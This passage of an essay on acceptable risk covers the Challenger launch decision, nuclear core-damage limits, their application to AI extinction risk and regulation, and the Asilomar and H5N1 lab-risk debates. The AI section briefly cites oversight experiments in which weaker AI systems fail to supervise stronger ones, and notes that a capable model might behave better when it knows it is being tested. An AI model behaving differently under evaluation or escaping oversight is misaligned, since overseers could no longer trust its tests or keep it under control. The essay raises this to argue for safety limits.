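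The engineers at Thiokol kept to the agreement, and none of them offered a more convenient judgment to replace Boisjoly's. The managers didn't need them to, because once Lund stopped acting as an engineer, four managers could decide by themselves.

### Vague rules and weak enforcement

Gogoll and colleagues argue that codes are too abstract to guide software developers, who end up choosing whichever value suits what they already wanted to do. Mitcham doubts that engineers can easily protect the public's safety, health and welfare when the public itself is unclear about them. Byrne (2000), reviewing Davis's book *Thinking Like an Engineer*, found that judging engineering by its own codes led Davis to conflicting results.

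"Paramount" doesn't specify how much safety is enough. Taken literally, it would forbid every shuttle launch, because staying on the ground is always safer. It's also unclear whether astronauts count as "the public". They accept dangers that airline passengers don't, but they can accept only the dangers they know about, and the head of NASA's astronaut office called the O-ring "the secret seal". Still, the clause was clear enough to answer the question that Mason put to Lund. The customer wanted to launch, the engineers thought the seals might fail, and the code put safety above the customer's wishes. Thiokol's engineers also knew from ordinary engineering practice not to fly outside the range they had tested.

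Weak enforcement is a bigger problem for Davis, because his agreement works only if nearly everyone keeps it. Even if each engineer has only a 1% chance of approving the design, the client in the example has a 63% chance of finding one who will if he can approach a hundred engineers instead of ten. Nearly all the societies that NSPE compared address the reporting of concerns to the authorities, but they enforce their codes differently. A society can expel a member who breaks its rules, but it can do much less for one who loses a job by following them. Gogoll and colleagues also cite an experiment in which reminding software developers of the ACM code had no observable effect on their decisions.

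After Boisjoly testified and gave the commission his memos, colleagues shunned him and Thiokol excluded him from redesigning the seals. He left the company with post-traumatic stress, sued it without success, and became an accident investigator who lectured on engineering ethics. The American Association for the Advancement of Science gave him its award for scientific freedom and responsibility in 1988, and he died in 2012. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, had also argued for delay that night, and the Online Ethics Center credits him with alerting the commission to the conference call. Thiokol demoted him, then reinstated him and put him in charge of the redesign after members of Congress, rather than a professional society, intervened.

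### Who supplies the probability

An expected-value calculation for a shuttle flight requires a probability of disaster, and estimates at NASA varied widely. Richard Feynman, in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 and managers at 1 in 100,000. If the managers were right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for about 300 years and expected to lose only one.

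Suppose a successful flight is worth 1 unit and a lost shuttle and crew −1,000. With the engineers' probability, the expected value is 0.99 − 10, or about −9. With the managers' probability and the same values, it is about 0.99. NASA flew the shuttle 135 times in all and lost two shuttles, which is close to the engineers' estimate. If the managers had been right, the chance of losing two or more in that many flights would have been about one in a million.

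But Feynman's evidence doesn't show that engineers always give honest numbers and managers don't. He also collected estimates of the chance that the shuttle's main engines, which worked perfectly on Challenger's last flight, would fail during a mission:

| Who made the estimate | Chance of failure |
|---|---|
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines | 1 in 10,000 |
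| Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre | 1 in 300 |
| An independent engineer advising NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |

The manufacturer's engineers were far more optimistic than NASA's own, and the outsider was the least optimistic. Four estimates are too few to establish a rule, but they fit the suspicion that people's estimates depend on what they stand to lose. Feynman suggested that NASA's managers may have wanted to reassure their government funders, or that they may have sincerely believed their number, which would make it harder to correct.

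Feynman found a better arrangement in the shuttle's flight software. A separate group tested each new version as a suspicious customer would, and treated any error found at that stage as very serious. Feynman thought this checking was as good as it could be, though managers had recently suggested cutting it back to save money. An organisation that intends to decide by expected value needs a similar independent check on its probability estimates, because otherwise the people who want the project to go ahead can choose estimates that justify it.

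### How damage became normal

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan disputed the idea that managers knowingly gambled with the crew's lives. She had expected to find misconduct, Aerossurance recounts, but after studying the commission's records and 160 interviews, she concluded that the managers had mostly followed the rules. Over several years, they and the engineers had come to accept damaged seals in small steps, each of which went through the proper reviews. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance.

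Much of the commission's own evidence supports her. The designers had expected no erosion of the rings. When it appeared, staff worked out how much a ring could lose and still seal, and Mulloy agreed under questioning that they accepted more erosion as the damage grew. After the flight that blackened the grease, Thiokol told NASA that the condition was "not desirable but is acceptable". Some officials claimed a safety factor of three, because the erosion was only a third as deep as it would have to be for a ring to fail. Feynman compared this to a bridge whose beam cracks a third of the way through under its ordinary load, which has no safety factor because the beam wasn't supposed to crack.

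*Power to Explore*, a history of NASA's Marshall centre, notes that discussion of the accident has been dominated by the commission's view that managers knew or should have known about the danger and failed to tell their superiors. Vaughan's account better explains the engineers' behaviour. Boisjoly told NASA on the call why he had been comfortable with flying in normal temperatures. In December 1985 McDonald had signed a request to close the seal problem in NASA's tracking system, although nobody had fixed it. Brian Russell, the engineer who asked him to sign, told the commission that he had asked "because I was asked to do it".

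She is less convincing about the rules. NASA required its staff to report launch constraints to more senior managers, and the commission found that these managers were never told about the seal constraint. Lund and Boisjoly also testified that demanding proof of danger reversed the usual practice.

If Vaughan is even partly right, the paramountcy clause has a serious limitation. It helps an engineer who knows that someone is asking her to put the schedule before safety, but an engineer who has gradually come to believe that damaged seals are safe can hold safety paramount and still approve the launch. Expected-value reasoning won't correct her mistake either, because the same belief lowers the probability of failure that she puts into the calculation.

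A limit is harder to dismiss if engineers set it before the first flight. Thiokol's engineers proposed theirs on the eve of a launch, and Mulloy could fairly object that the shuttle had flown 24 times without it. McDonald thought a limit already existed, because he understood that Thiokol had qualified the boosters only for temperatures between 40°F and 90°F. Mulloy answered that the 40°F referred to the average temperature of the propellant, which was 55°F that night. McDonald called this asinine because there was so much propellant that it would cool by only a few degrees after several hours at 100 below zero.

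## Nuclear power plants: legal limits on the chance of disaster

Nobody may run a nuclear reactor without a licence, so nuclear engineers argue about acceptable risk years before a reactor starts up. The operator has to persuade a regulator that the plant is safe enough, partly by calculating the probability of a disaster. Keeping that probability low is one of the engineers' duties.

The accident they most want to prevent is core damage, in which the fuel overheats until it breaks up or melts. Fuel keeps producing heat for days after the chain reaction stops, so a plant still needs cooling, and usually power for its pumps, after shutdown.

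### Calculating the chance of core damage

Engineers use probabilistic risk assessment to estimate how often a plant will have such an accident. They begin with an initiating event, which is anything that disturbs the plant, such as a burst pipe or the loss of power from the grid. They then draw an event tree, a diagram with branches for whether each system that should respond works or fails. To estimate how often the plant will follow a given path through the tree, they multiply the frequency of the initiating event by the probability of each branch along the path.

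A hypothetical reactor loses grid power once every 20 years on average. When it does, its backup diesel generators fail to start 1 time in 100. A pump driven by the reactor's own steam can then cool the fuel until the pump's control batteries run out, but the pump fails 1 time in 20. If the pump works, there is a 4% chance that grid power returns too late to prevent fuel damage. If the pump fails, there is much less time to restore power, and the chance rises to 20%.

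| Path after the grid fails | Calculation | Frequency per year | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diesels start | 0.05 × 0.99 | 0.0495 | Safe |
| Diesels fail, pump works, grid returns in time | 0.05 × 0.01 × 0.95 × 0.96 | 0.000456 | Safe |
| Diesels fail, pump works, grid returns too late | 0.05 × 0.01 × 0.95 × 0.04 | 0.000019 | Core damage |
| Diesels fail, pump fails, grid returns in time | 0.05 × 0.01 × 0.05 × 0.80 | 0.000020 | Safe |
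| Diesels fail, pump fails, grid returns too late | 0.05 × 0.01 × 0.05 × 0.20 | 0.000005 | Core damage |

The probabilities of the two paths to core damage add up to 0.000024 a year, or about 1 in 42,000. Engineers repeat this calculation for every other initiating event they can think of and add the results. They take failure probabilities from maintenance records where they can, and otherwise use a fault tree, which works backwards from a failure to the combinations of smaller faults that could cause it.

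Even someone who distrusts the total can use the tree to compare improvements. A pump that never failed would improve the figure only to 1 in 50,000, because most of the risk comes from the batteries running flat while the pump is working. Bigger batteries that cut the 4% to 1% would improve it to about 1 in 100,000.

But the multiplication understates the risk if one cause can disable several systems at once, as with the three safety valves in Hansson's factory. Suppose that once in 1,000 years a flood cuts off the grid for days and disables both the diesels and the batteries. This will almost always damage the core, so the flood alone adds about 1 in 1,000 a year to the frequency of core damage, some 40 times the total in the table.

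The results also depend on who does the analysis. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American group critical of the nuclear industry's safety record, compared the official risk studies of sister plants. Sequoyah and Watts Bar in Tennessee have the same design and the same owner, yet analysts originally estimated that Watts Bar was about 13 times more likely to have an accident. They later recalculated and estimated that it was twice as likely. Two similar plants can differ in real ways, but most of this gap disappeared through recalculation alone.

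### The American and British limits

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted its safety goals in 1986. Its general aim, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1986), was that a nuclear plant should expose individuals to "no significant additional risk to life and health". The NRC turned this aim into two numerical limits for people living near a plant. Their risk of prompt death in a reactor accident shouldn't exceed 0.1% of their risk of prompt death in all other accidents, and their risk of fatal cancer from the plant shouldn't exceed 0.1% of their risk of fatal cancer from all other causes. About 1 American in 2,000 died in an accident each year, and about 1 in 500 died of cancer, so the limits come to roughly 1 in 2 million and 1 in 500,000 a year.

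The NRC also uses a benchmark for the reactor itself of no more than about one core-damage accident per 10,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). In the made-up plant, core damage from losing grid power would account for about a quarter of that benchmark frequency.

The 0.1% figure looks a little arbitrary, as Nozick feared any such cut-off would, and many in the industry asked for 1%. But the NRC at least tied its figure to dangers people already live with, and published a trial version in 1983 for people to criticise.

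In Britain, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates safety at work, first published its limits for nuclear power stations in 1988. According to HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, the limits divide risks into three regions. A risk of death above about 1 in 10,000 a year for a member of the public is unacceptable, except in extraordinary circumstances. A risk below about 1 in a million a year is broadly acceptable. A risk between these levels is tolerable only if the operator has made it "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. Workers may face a risk of up to 1 in 1,000 a year, partly because they have some choice about the job and earn a living from it.

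"Reasonably practicable" got its meaning from a 1949 court case over a miner's death. The HSE still quotes the judgment, under which an employer must take a precaution unless there is "a gross disproportion" between the sacrifice and the risk. Suppose that 10,000 people near a plant each have a 1 in 20,000 chance a year of dying because of it, and that a filter would halve the chance for 30 years. The filter would prevent 0.25 deaths a year, or 7.5 in all. If preventing a death is valued at £2 million, the benefit is £15 million, and ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject a filter that cost £40 million. But if the regulator treats a cost as grossly disproportionate only when it is more than three times the benefit, the operator must fit the filter unless it costs more than £45 million.

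The British system combines duty-based and expected-value reasoning. Its upper limit on risk is much like a numerical deontological constraint, because an operator can't justify exceeding it by promising cheaper electricity. The limit allows an exception in extraordinary circumstances, so it is a threshold deontologist's constraint rather than an absolutist's. Below the limit, the operator may weigh costs against lives but must give the lives extra weight.

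Someone who reasons by expected value can object that these limits may increase deaths overall. Smoke from coal kills far more people per unit of electricity than nuclear power does, so more people die if the rules make reactors too expensive to build and people burn coal instead. A nuclear regulator can correctly answer that its job is to make reactors safe and that someone else is responsible for coal, but this division of responsibility doesn't prevent the deaths from smoke.

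Neither country's numbers are strictly law. The NRC notes that its policy statement "was not a regulation", though it influenced later rules. American operators must also meet detailed engineering requirements, such as those for emergency cooling, however low their calculated risk. British operators have a legal duty to do what is reasonably practicable, and HSE's figures are guidance on what that means.

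### Comparing the numbers with the accidents

Five commercial power reactors have suffered severe core damage: one at Three Mile Island in 1979, one at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima Daiichi in 2011. A single tsunami caused the three meltdowns at Fukushima, so counting three accidents is fairer than counting five. The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, in which two accidents would be expected at the American benchmark rate. If accidents happened independently at that rate, the chance of three or more would be about 1 in 3.

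The count depends on which accidents qualify. Some fuel also melted at the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit in 1966, and at Saint-Laurent in France in 1969 and 1980. Including those brings the total to six, and the chance of at least six accidents at the benchmark rate is about 1 in 60.

The accident record gives more reason to doubt operators who claim to do much better than the benchmark. If the true rate were 1 in 50,000 per reactor-year, the chance of three or more accidents would be less than 1%. This comparison is partly unfair to those operators because it includes Chernobyl, which had a design that Western regulators wouldn't have licensed. American reactors have had one such accident in roughly 5,000 reactor-years, which is too little experience to tell a rate of 1 in 10,000 from 1 in 50,000 with any confidence.

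In 2008 engineers at TEPCO, the company that ran the Fukushima plant, calculated that a tsunami there could rise more than 15 metres, far higher than the plant's defences allowed for. Managers put off building protection and asked for more study. In March 2011 an earthquake cut the plant off from the grid, and a wave of about that height flooded nearly all the diesel generators at once.

### Applying the limits to AI

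Hubinger's estimate of the extinction risk from AI, above 10%, covers a decade, so we need a yearly figure to compare it with nuclear limits. If the chance is exactly 10% and the yearly risk r stays the same throughout, then

(1 − r)¹⁰ = 0.9, so r = 1 − 0.9^(1/10) ≈ 0.0105

That is about 1% a year on average, though the risk would probably start lower and rise as the systems became more capable.

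| Limit | Chance per year | How many times larger a 1% risk is |
|---|---|---|
| British upper limit for a member of the public | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| American benchmark for core damage in one reactor | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| British broadly acceptable level | 1 in 1 million | 10,000 |
| American goal for prompt deaths near a plant | 1 in 2 million | 20,000 |

Even these comparisons favor AI. Core damage often kills nobody. About half the core melted at Three Mile Island, and there were no immediate deaths. The limits on individual risk are meant for the relatively few people who live near a plant. If all 8 billion people faced a 1 in 10,000 annual chance of death, the expected toll would be 800,000 deaths a year.

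HSE has a separate criterion for accidents that kill many people at once. Its *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, which extended the nuclear framework to other industries, classes an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its chance is above 1 in 5,000 a year. A 1% risk of killing everybody is about 50 times that limit. If the permitted frequency fell in proportion to the number of deaths, the limit for 8 billion deaths would be 1 in 800 billion a year. HSE never meant its criterion to apply to extinction, and nobody could show that any risk is that low.

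The nuclear benchmark also applies to each reactor separately. If the world's 440 or so reactors all just met it, core damage would occur somewhere about every 23 years. People can recover from a regional disaster every few decades but not from extinction, so any limit on extinction risk would have to cover all developers together. If five companies each just met a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year, their combined risk would be nearly 1 in 2,000 a year.

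A person exposed to the British upper limit of risk every year for 80 years would have about a 0.8% chance of dying as a result. A single 10% risk is about 12 times that. A developer might prefer this comparison and call the yearly one misleading, because a reactor is dangerous for as long as it runs, whereas the most dangerous period of AI development may come only once.

Doubting Hubinger's estimate doesn't help much, either. Suppose someone thinks there is a 1% chance that the risk is 10%, and a 99% chance that there is no risk. Their estimate is then 0.1% over the decade, or about 1 in 10,000 a year, which is at the upper limit. To bring it down to the broadly acceptable level, they would have to be 99.99% sure that there was no risk.

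HSE's framework has transferred well to other industries so far. People who commented on the draft of *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* found no area in which its criteria would cause difficulties. But HSE had cautioned that industries needn't all have the same limits, since people accept some hazards more readily than others. A limit for AI would need its own justification, and it's hard to think of a good reason to make it looser than the limit for a nuclear power station.

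### Proposals for a numerical limit

In their voluntary safety policies, AI companies usually set limits on what a model can do. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) contrasts these capability thresholds with risk thresholds. A capability threshold might be the point at which a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, while a risk threshold would be the highest acceptable chance of, say, an attack that killed a thousand people.

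Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies first choose a risk threshold and then use it to set the capability thresholds. Suppose the highest acceptable chance of such an attack is 1 in 100,000 a year, and about ten people a year would attempt one with a model's help. Each attempt could then have no more than a 1 in a million chance of success. No test can measure a chance that small directly, so the company would have to judge which abilities would raise it and test for those. Until risk estimates improve, they recommend that companies rely mainly on the capability thresholds. They think regulators should ultimately set the risk thresholds.

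Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, wants developers to prove their systems safe before release, as nuclear operators have to. He has suggested a limit of about 1 in 100 million a year on the chance of extinction. That would mean about 80 expected deaths a year worldwide, not counting the loss of future generations. Hubinger's estimate is about a million times higher.

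The physicist Max Tegmark has asked companies to calculate the Compton constant, the probability that a race to build AI smarter than people ends with humans losing control. He named it after Arthur Compton, who reportedly accepted a chance of about three in a million that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere. Tegmark and three colleagues made a first attempt at this calculation in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025). They studied games in which a weaker AI system supervises a stronger one, and rated the systems' skill on the Elo scale used in chess. When the stronger system was rated 400 points higher, supervision worked just over half the time in a debating game and less than 15% of the time in the other three games. They estimated that the Compton constant is above 90%.

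Critics of numerical limits say that no accepted method can produce the number. Tegmark's calculation is explicit, but four games are weak evidence about whether humanity would lose control of real systems. An event tree needs a list of what could go wrong and records of how often each safeguard fails, and nobody has either for a kind of AI that doesn't exist yet. A capable AI model might also behave better because someone is testing it, which isn't a problem when testing a diesel generator. Even for a well-understood machine like a nuclear reactor, the two studies of Watts Bar and Sequoyah differed by a factor of 13. Informed people's estimates of extinction risk from AI range from well under 1% to over 90%.

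This is a strong objection to using a calculated number to approve a model, but a weaker one to having a limit, because a regulator can refuse an application when the applicant doesn't know the risk. In January 2022 the NRC rejected Oklo's application to build a small reactor in Idaho because the company hadn't supplied enough information about possible accidents and other topics. The agency hadn't found the design dangerous, and it left Oklo free to apply again.

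An AI developer can fairly respond that nuclear power itself wouldn't have passed such a test at first. American regulators licensed the early commercial reactors in the 1950s and 1960s, before anyone had done a full probabilistic risk assessment. The regulators asked engineers to assume the worst accident considered credible and show that the plant could contain it. AI developers could do something similar without calculating a probability, but they would have to show that they could contain a system that had escaped their control, which may be harder than estimating the odds.

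### Who would decide

Three bills before the US Congress would give the government more power over frontier AI, and none had become law by early December 2026. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them. Each would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models:

- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, is closest to nuclear licensing. A developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent organisations would do the testing.
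- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before anyone used them, even internally. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and officials could also limit how fast a company's models gained new capabilities.
- **The FRONTIER Act**, from Representative Lori Trahan, also relies on independent organisations, but sets no binding federal safety standards.

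Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest. They point out that most of it would take 18 months to come into force, though the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once. Rep. Sara Jacobs, one of the Act's sponsors, says in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) that "no industry gets to police itself".

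The July version of the FRONTIER Act came close to writing expected-value reasoning into law. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the bill would have treated catastrophic risk as acceptable once a model's expected benefits outweighed it. The bill defined a catastrophe as an incident with at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. HSE also uses a threshold of 50 deaths, but it limits how likely such an accident may be. The July bill set no such limit, so a developer who expected large enough benefits could have met its test with almost any risk.

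That version also put the burden of proof on the government in an emergency. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, but would have to justify the order if the developer challenged it. Even a final order would expire after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding. These rules would protect companies from arbitrary officials. They would also put the Secretary in much the same position as Thiokol's engineers, who had to prove that a launch was unsafe.

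The US government already blocks some releases without such a law. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order stating that it did not authorise mandatory licensing of AI models. Ten days later the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's models, Mythos and Fable, which ended public access to them. OpenAI then limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request until officials cleared it in July. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress calls the arrangement "voluntary" in name only. The administration still hadn't published its framework in mid-October, when Conner asked in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) which models it covered. Anyone can argue that 0.1% is too high because the NRC publishes its safety goals, but nobody outside the process can say what risk the administration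 is willing to accept from an AI model.

The companies have meanwhile given some outsiders access. In September, Schiff (2026) welcomed the idea of "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, would have access much like an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI described similar agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. These organisations may publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

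Anthropic compared its visitors to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. The NRC likewise keeps resident inspectors at every American nuclear plant, but it can close a plant, whereas METR can publish its concerns and Anthropic still decides what to do about them. Publication could embarrass the company into changing its mind, particularly if customers or legislators are paying attention. According to Hashim and colleagues, the White House has also given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, but an auditor has some reason to please the company that hires it.

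Legal power isn't enough if the regulator is reluctant to use it. Japan's nuclear safety agency belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and it didn't make TEPCO build better defences against tsunamis. A parliamentary inquiry later called the Fukushima accident man-made. The NRC was firmer in March 1987, when it ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. The reactors stayed off for about two years.

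## Gene splicing and engineered flu viruses: precaution in the laboratory

In the early 1970s, biologists didn't need permission to move genes between species, unlike nuclear operators, who need a licence before they start a reactor. The biologists chose to pause some of the work before they had any evidence that it would hurt anyone. Forty years later, biologists who made flu viruses more contagious couldn't agree on whether a laboratory accident was a serious danger or practically impossible.

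### The pause of 1974

Recombinant DNA is DNA made by joining pieces from different organisms. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing to join bacterial genes to DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. The next step would have been to put the result into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, phoned him to object. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, quotes Pollack's worry that "it would be a real disaster" if one of the agents researchers were handling turned out to cause cancer in people. Berg was annoyed, but he consulted other colleagues and then put the experiment on hold.

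Two years later Herbert Boyer described a much easier way to join DNA from any two organisms. In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off experiments that would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and experiments that would join DNA from animal viruses to bacterial DNA. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* calls this the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science. Many scientists protested, but all of them complied.

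The pause lasted until February 1975, when 155 people, 21 of them journalists, met at the Asilomar conference centre on the California coast. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues reported in *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA* that an overwhelming majority supported resuming most of the research under safe conditions. The organisers' statement, *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975), set out four levels of containment, each matched to an estimated level of risk. Minimal-risk work required only lab coats and a ban on eating at the bench. Moderate-risk work required gloves, a room at lower air pressure than its surroundings, and bacteria too weak to thrive outside the laboratory. High-risk work also required airlocks and showers. Scientists were still to postpone a few experiments, such as copying genes for toxins or DNA from highly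 dangerous microbes.

The weakened bacteria helped with a problem facing any precautionary ban. People need research to find out whether a technology is dangerous, but that research may itself be dangerous. *Trust in Science* describes how hard this was to avoid with recombinant DNA, because studying it required microbes, which can escape and multiply. Containment let biologists learn about the risk while exposing other people to less of it. Berg and colleagues wanted the rules to be strictest at the start and to change as evidence came in. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, adopted such guidelines in 1976 and later relaxed them.

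Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA*, wrote that scientists had since done hundreds of millions of recombinant DNA experiments without any documented harm to public health. That doesn't make the pause a mistake, just as holding up didn't make the bridge in Hansson's example safe. Biologists in 1974 couldn't have known how things would turn out, and the pause delayed a few kinds of experiment by about seven months. But Asilomar is also weak evidence that such precautions work. Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, thinks it unclear how well they would have protected people if the dangers had been real.

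### Why scientists complied, and what Asilomar left out

Nobody enforced the pause. The field was small, its most respected members had signed the letter, and they had kept the list of experiments short partly so that others would accept it. The later guidelines were easier to enforce, because scientists who broke them could lose their NIH funding. Companies also followed the guidelines, although they didn't depend on that funding.

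The scientists also had selfish reasons to be careful. On the last night at Asilomar, the law professor Roger Dworkin told them what might happen to them in court if their work hurt someone. Grace reports that the talk frightened them and encouraged them to agree on recommendations the next day. Many also feared that politicians would regulate them if they didn't regulate themselves. After the conference, politicians still tried to regulate the research. Fredrickson describes about five years of angry hearings, draft laws and court cases, and the city council in Cambridge, Massachusetts, banned the research for a time.

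Critics of Asilomar object to who made the decision and what they left off the agenda. The organisers deliberately excluded biological weapons and the genetic engineering of humans. Most participants wanted the research to continue, and few had expertise in public health or ecology. *CRISPR Democracy*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, calls the popular memory of Asilomar a "mythic construct" and argues that experts who treat public opposition as ignorance deprive society of the freedom to choose what kind of progress it wants. Berg replied that the omitted subjects were still far off and that three days was barely enough to discuss the immediate health risks. That is a reasonable defence of the agenda, but it doesn't explain why the people facing the risk had so little say.

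Letting scientists judge their own work also had a simpler problem. Berg, James Watson and Maxine Singer, who helped to bring about the pause or the conference, each noticed that scientists thought their own experiments were safe but agreed that other people's might not be. Pollack admitted that he would probably have talked himself out of his worries if the experiment had been his.

### Bird flu in ferrets

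By 2011, the H5N1 bird flu virus had killed about 60% of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread from one person to another. That year, two teams altered it so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Ron Fouchier led one team in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other in Wisconsin and Tokyo. Both teams had NIH funding, according to *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments*. The teams wanted to know which mutations to watch for in wild viruses.

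The US government's biosecurity advisers asked the teams not to publish, in case somebody used the details to make a weapon. As *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates* recounts, flu researchers then announced a 60-day pause in early 2012, which ended up lasting about a year. Both papers came out during the pause, after the advisers had changed their minds.

In October 2014 the White House paused new funding for "gain-of-function" experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more contagious in mammals. (SARS and MERS are deadly lung diseases caused by coronaviruses.) The pause affected 18 of more than 250 NIH projects on these viruses.

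Some objections to the experiments appealed to duty. Lipsitch and Galvani (2014), in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, started from the Nuremberg Code, the rules for research on human beings that judges wrote after trying Nazi doctors. They read it as forbidding an experiment that puts lives at risk unless the humanitarian benefit is large enough to offset the risk and no safer method could achieve that benefit. Applying this duty requires estimating both the benefit and the risk. But the duty also forbids a scientist who could get the same knowledge safely from running the dangerous experiment, even if its benefits exceed its harms.

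### Estimating the deaths from a laboratory accident

Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Harvard, then tried to estimate the risk with Thomas Inglesby, a specialist in health security. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, started with American accident records. Laboratories registered to handle dangerous microbes had reported four infections at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level, in 2,044 laboratory-years. That is about 0.2% a year. Simple models of outbreaks gave a 5% to 60% chance that an infected worker would start a pandemic. Past flu pandemics had infected 24% to 38% of the world's population, then about 7 billion, and the new virus might kill 1% to 60% of the people it infected. Multiplying the lowest figures together, and then the highest, gives the expected deaths for each year that one laboratory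 does this work:

Lowest: 0.002 × 0.05 × (0.24 × 7 billion × 0.01) ≈ 1,700

Highest: 0.002 × 0.60 × (0.38 × 7 billion × 0.60) ≈ 1.9 million

With some rounding along the way, they published a range of 2,000 to 1.4 million. (They also printed 2 million as the death toll of the mildest pandemic, where their inputs give about 17 million. This looks like a slip, because their final figure of 2,000 only makes sense with the larger toll.)

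The chance of causing a pandemic was between about 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 800 a year, so in almost every year nobody would die. But most of that range is above HSE's limit of 1 in 5,000 a year for an accident that kills 50 people, and even the mildest of these pandemics would kill millions.

By expected value, a year's work in one laboratory would justify its risk only if it saved at least 2,000 more lives than the best other use of the money, such as work on vaccines. Lipsitch and Inglesby considered it very unlikely that experiments making bird flu more contagious would meet this standard, though they were open to other work covered by the pause.

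Fouchier, in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, replied in 2015 that they had ignored the precautions at laboratories like his. He started from the same accident records and estimated that a worker in his laboratory would catch a virus and pass it on less than once in 33 billion years. Compared with the highest probability in Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate, that is about 40 million times less likely. The difference breaks down as follows:

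| Fouchier's adjustment | Reduces the risk by a factor of |
|---|---|
| Counting only infections with viruses, for a laboratory with ten workers | 14 |
| Airtight cabinets, training and working in pairs | 10 |
| Vaccinating the workers | 3 |
| Giving antiviral drugs after any exposure | 5 |
| Infected workers shed less virus because of the vaccine and drugs | 100 |
| Quarantining exposed workers | 100 |
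| The altered virus spreads less well | 2 |

Most of the gap comes from the two factors of 100, one for vaccines and drugs and the other for quarantine. In *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*, Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015) thought that vaccines and drugs might reduce an infected worker's contagiousness by a factor of five to eight if everything went well. They objected that Fouchier had no data for the quarantine factor or for his factor of 10 for a safer laboratory. They also thought he had counted vaccines and drugs twice, because many workers in the original accident records already had that protection.

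The first adjustment is also weaker than it looks. None of the four recorded infections involved a virus, but even if the true rate of viral infections were 3 in 2,044 laboratory-years, there would be about a 5% chance of recording none. So the records can't rule out a rate for viruses nearly as high as the 0.2% that Lipsitch and Inglesby used.

A more basic problem is that Fouchier multiplied the factors as if the safeguards failed independently, which is the mistake in Hansson's example of the three safety valves. If a worker doesn't notice an infection, nobody treats her with drugs or quarantines her. If 1 infection in 20 goes unnoticed, quarantine can't reduce the risk by more than a factor of 20, however well it works in the other 19 cases. In three American accidents that came to light in 2014, staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention sent dangerous material out of secure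 laboratories because they thought it was harmless, so the training and airtight cabinets in those laboratories couldn't protect people in the laboratories that received it.

Fouchier had a better point about the death toll. A virus adapted to ferrets might spread poorly between people, and the 60% death rate is probably too high because doctors miss mild cases. Lipsitch and Inglesby accepted that the altered viruses might be harmless to people, but noted that this would also make the experiments less useful. If only a quarter of the viruses that spread between ferrets were dangerous to people, the expected deaths would fall to a quarter, which is still a lot, and three out of four warnings based on the experiments would be false alarms.

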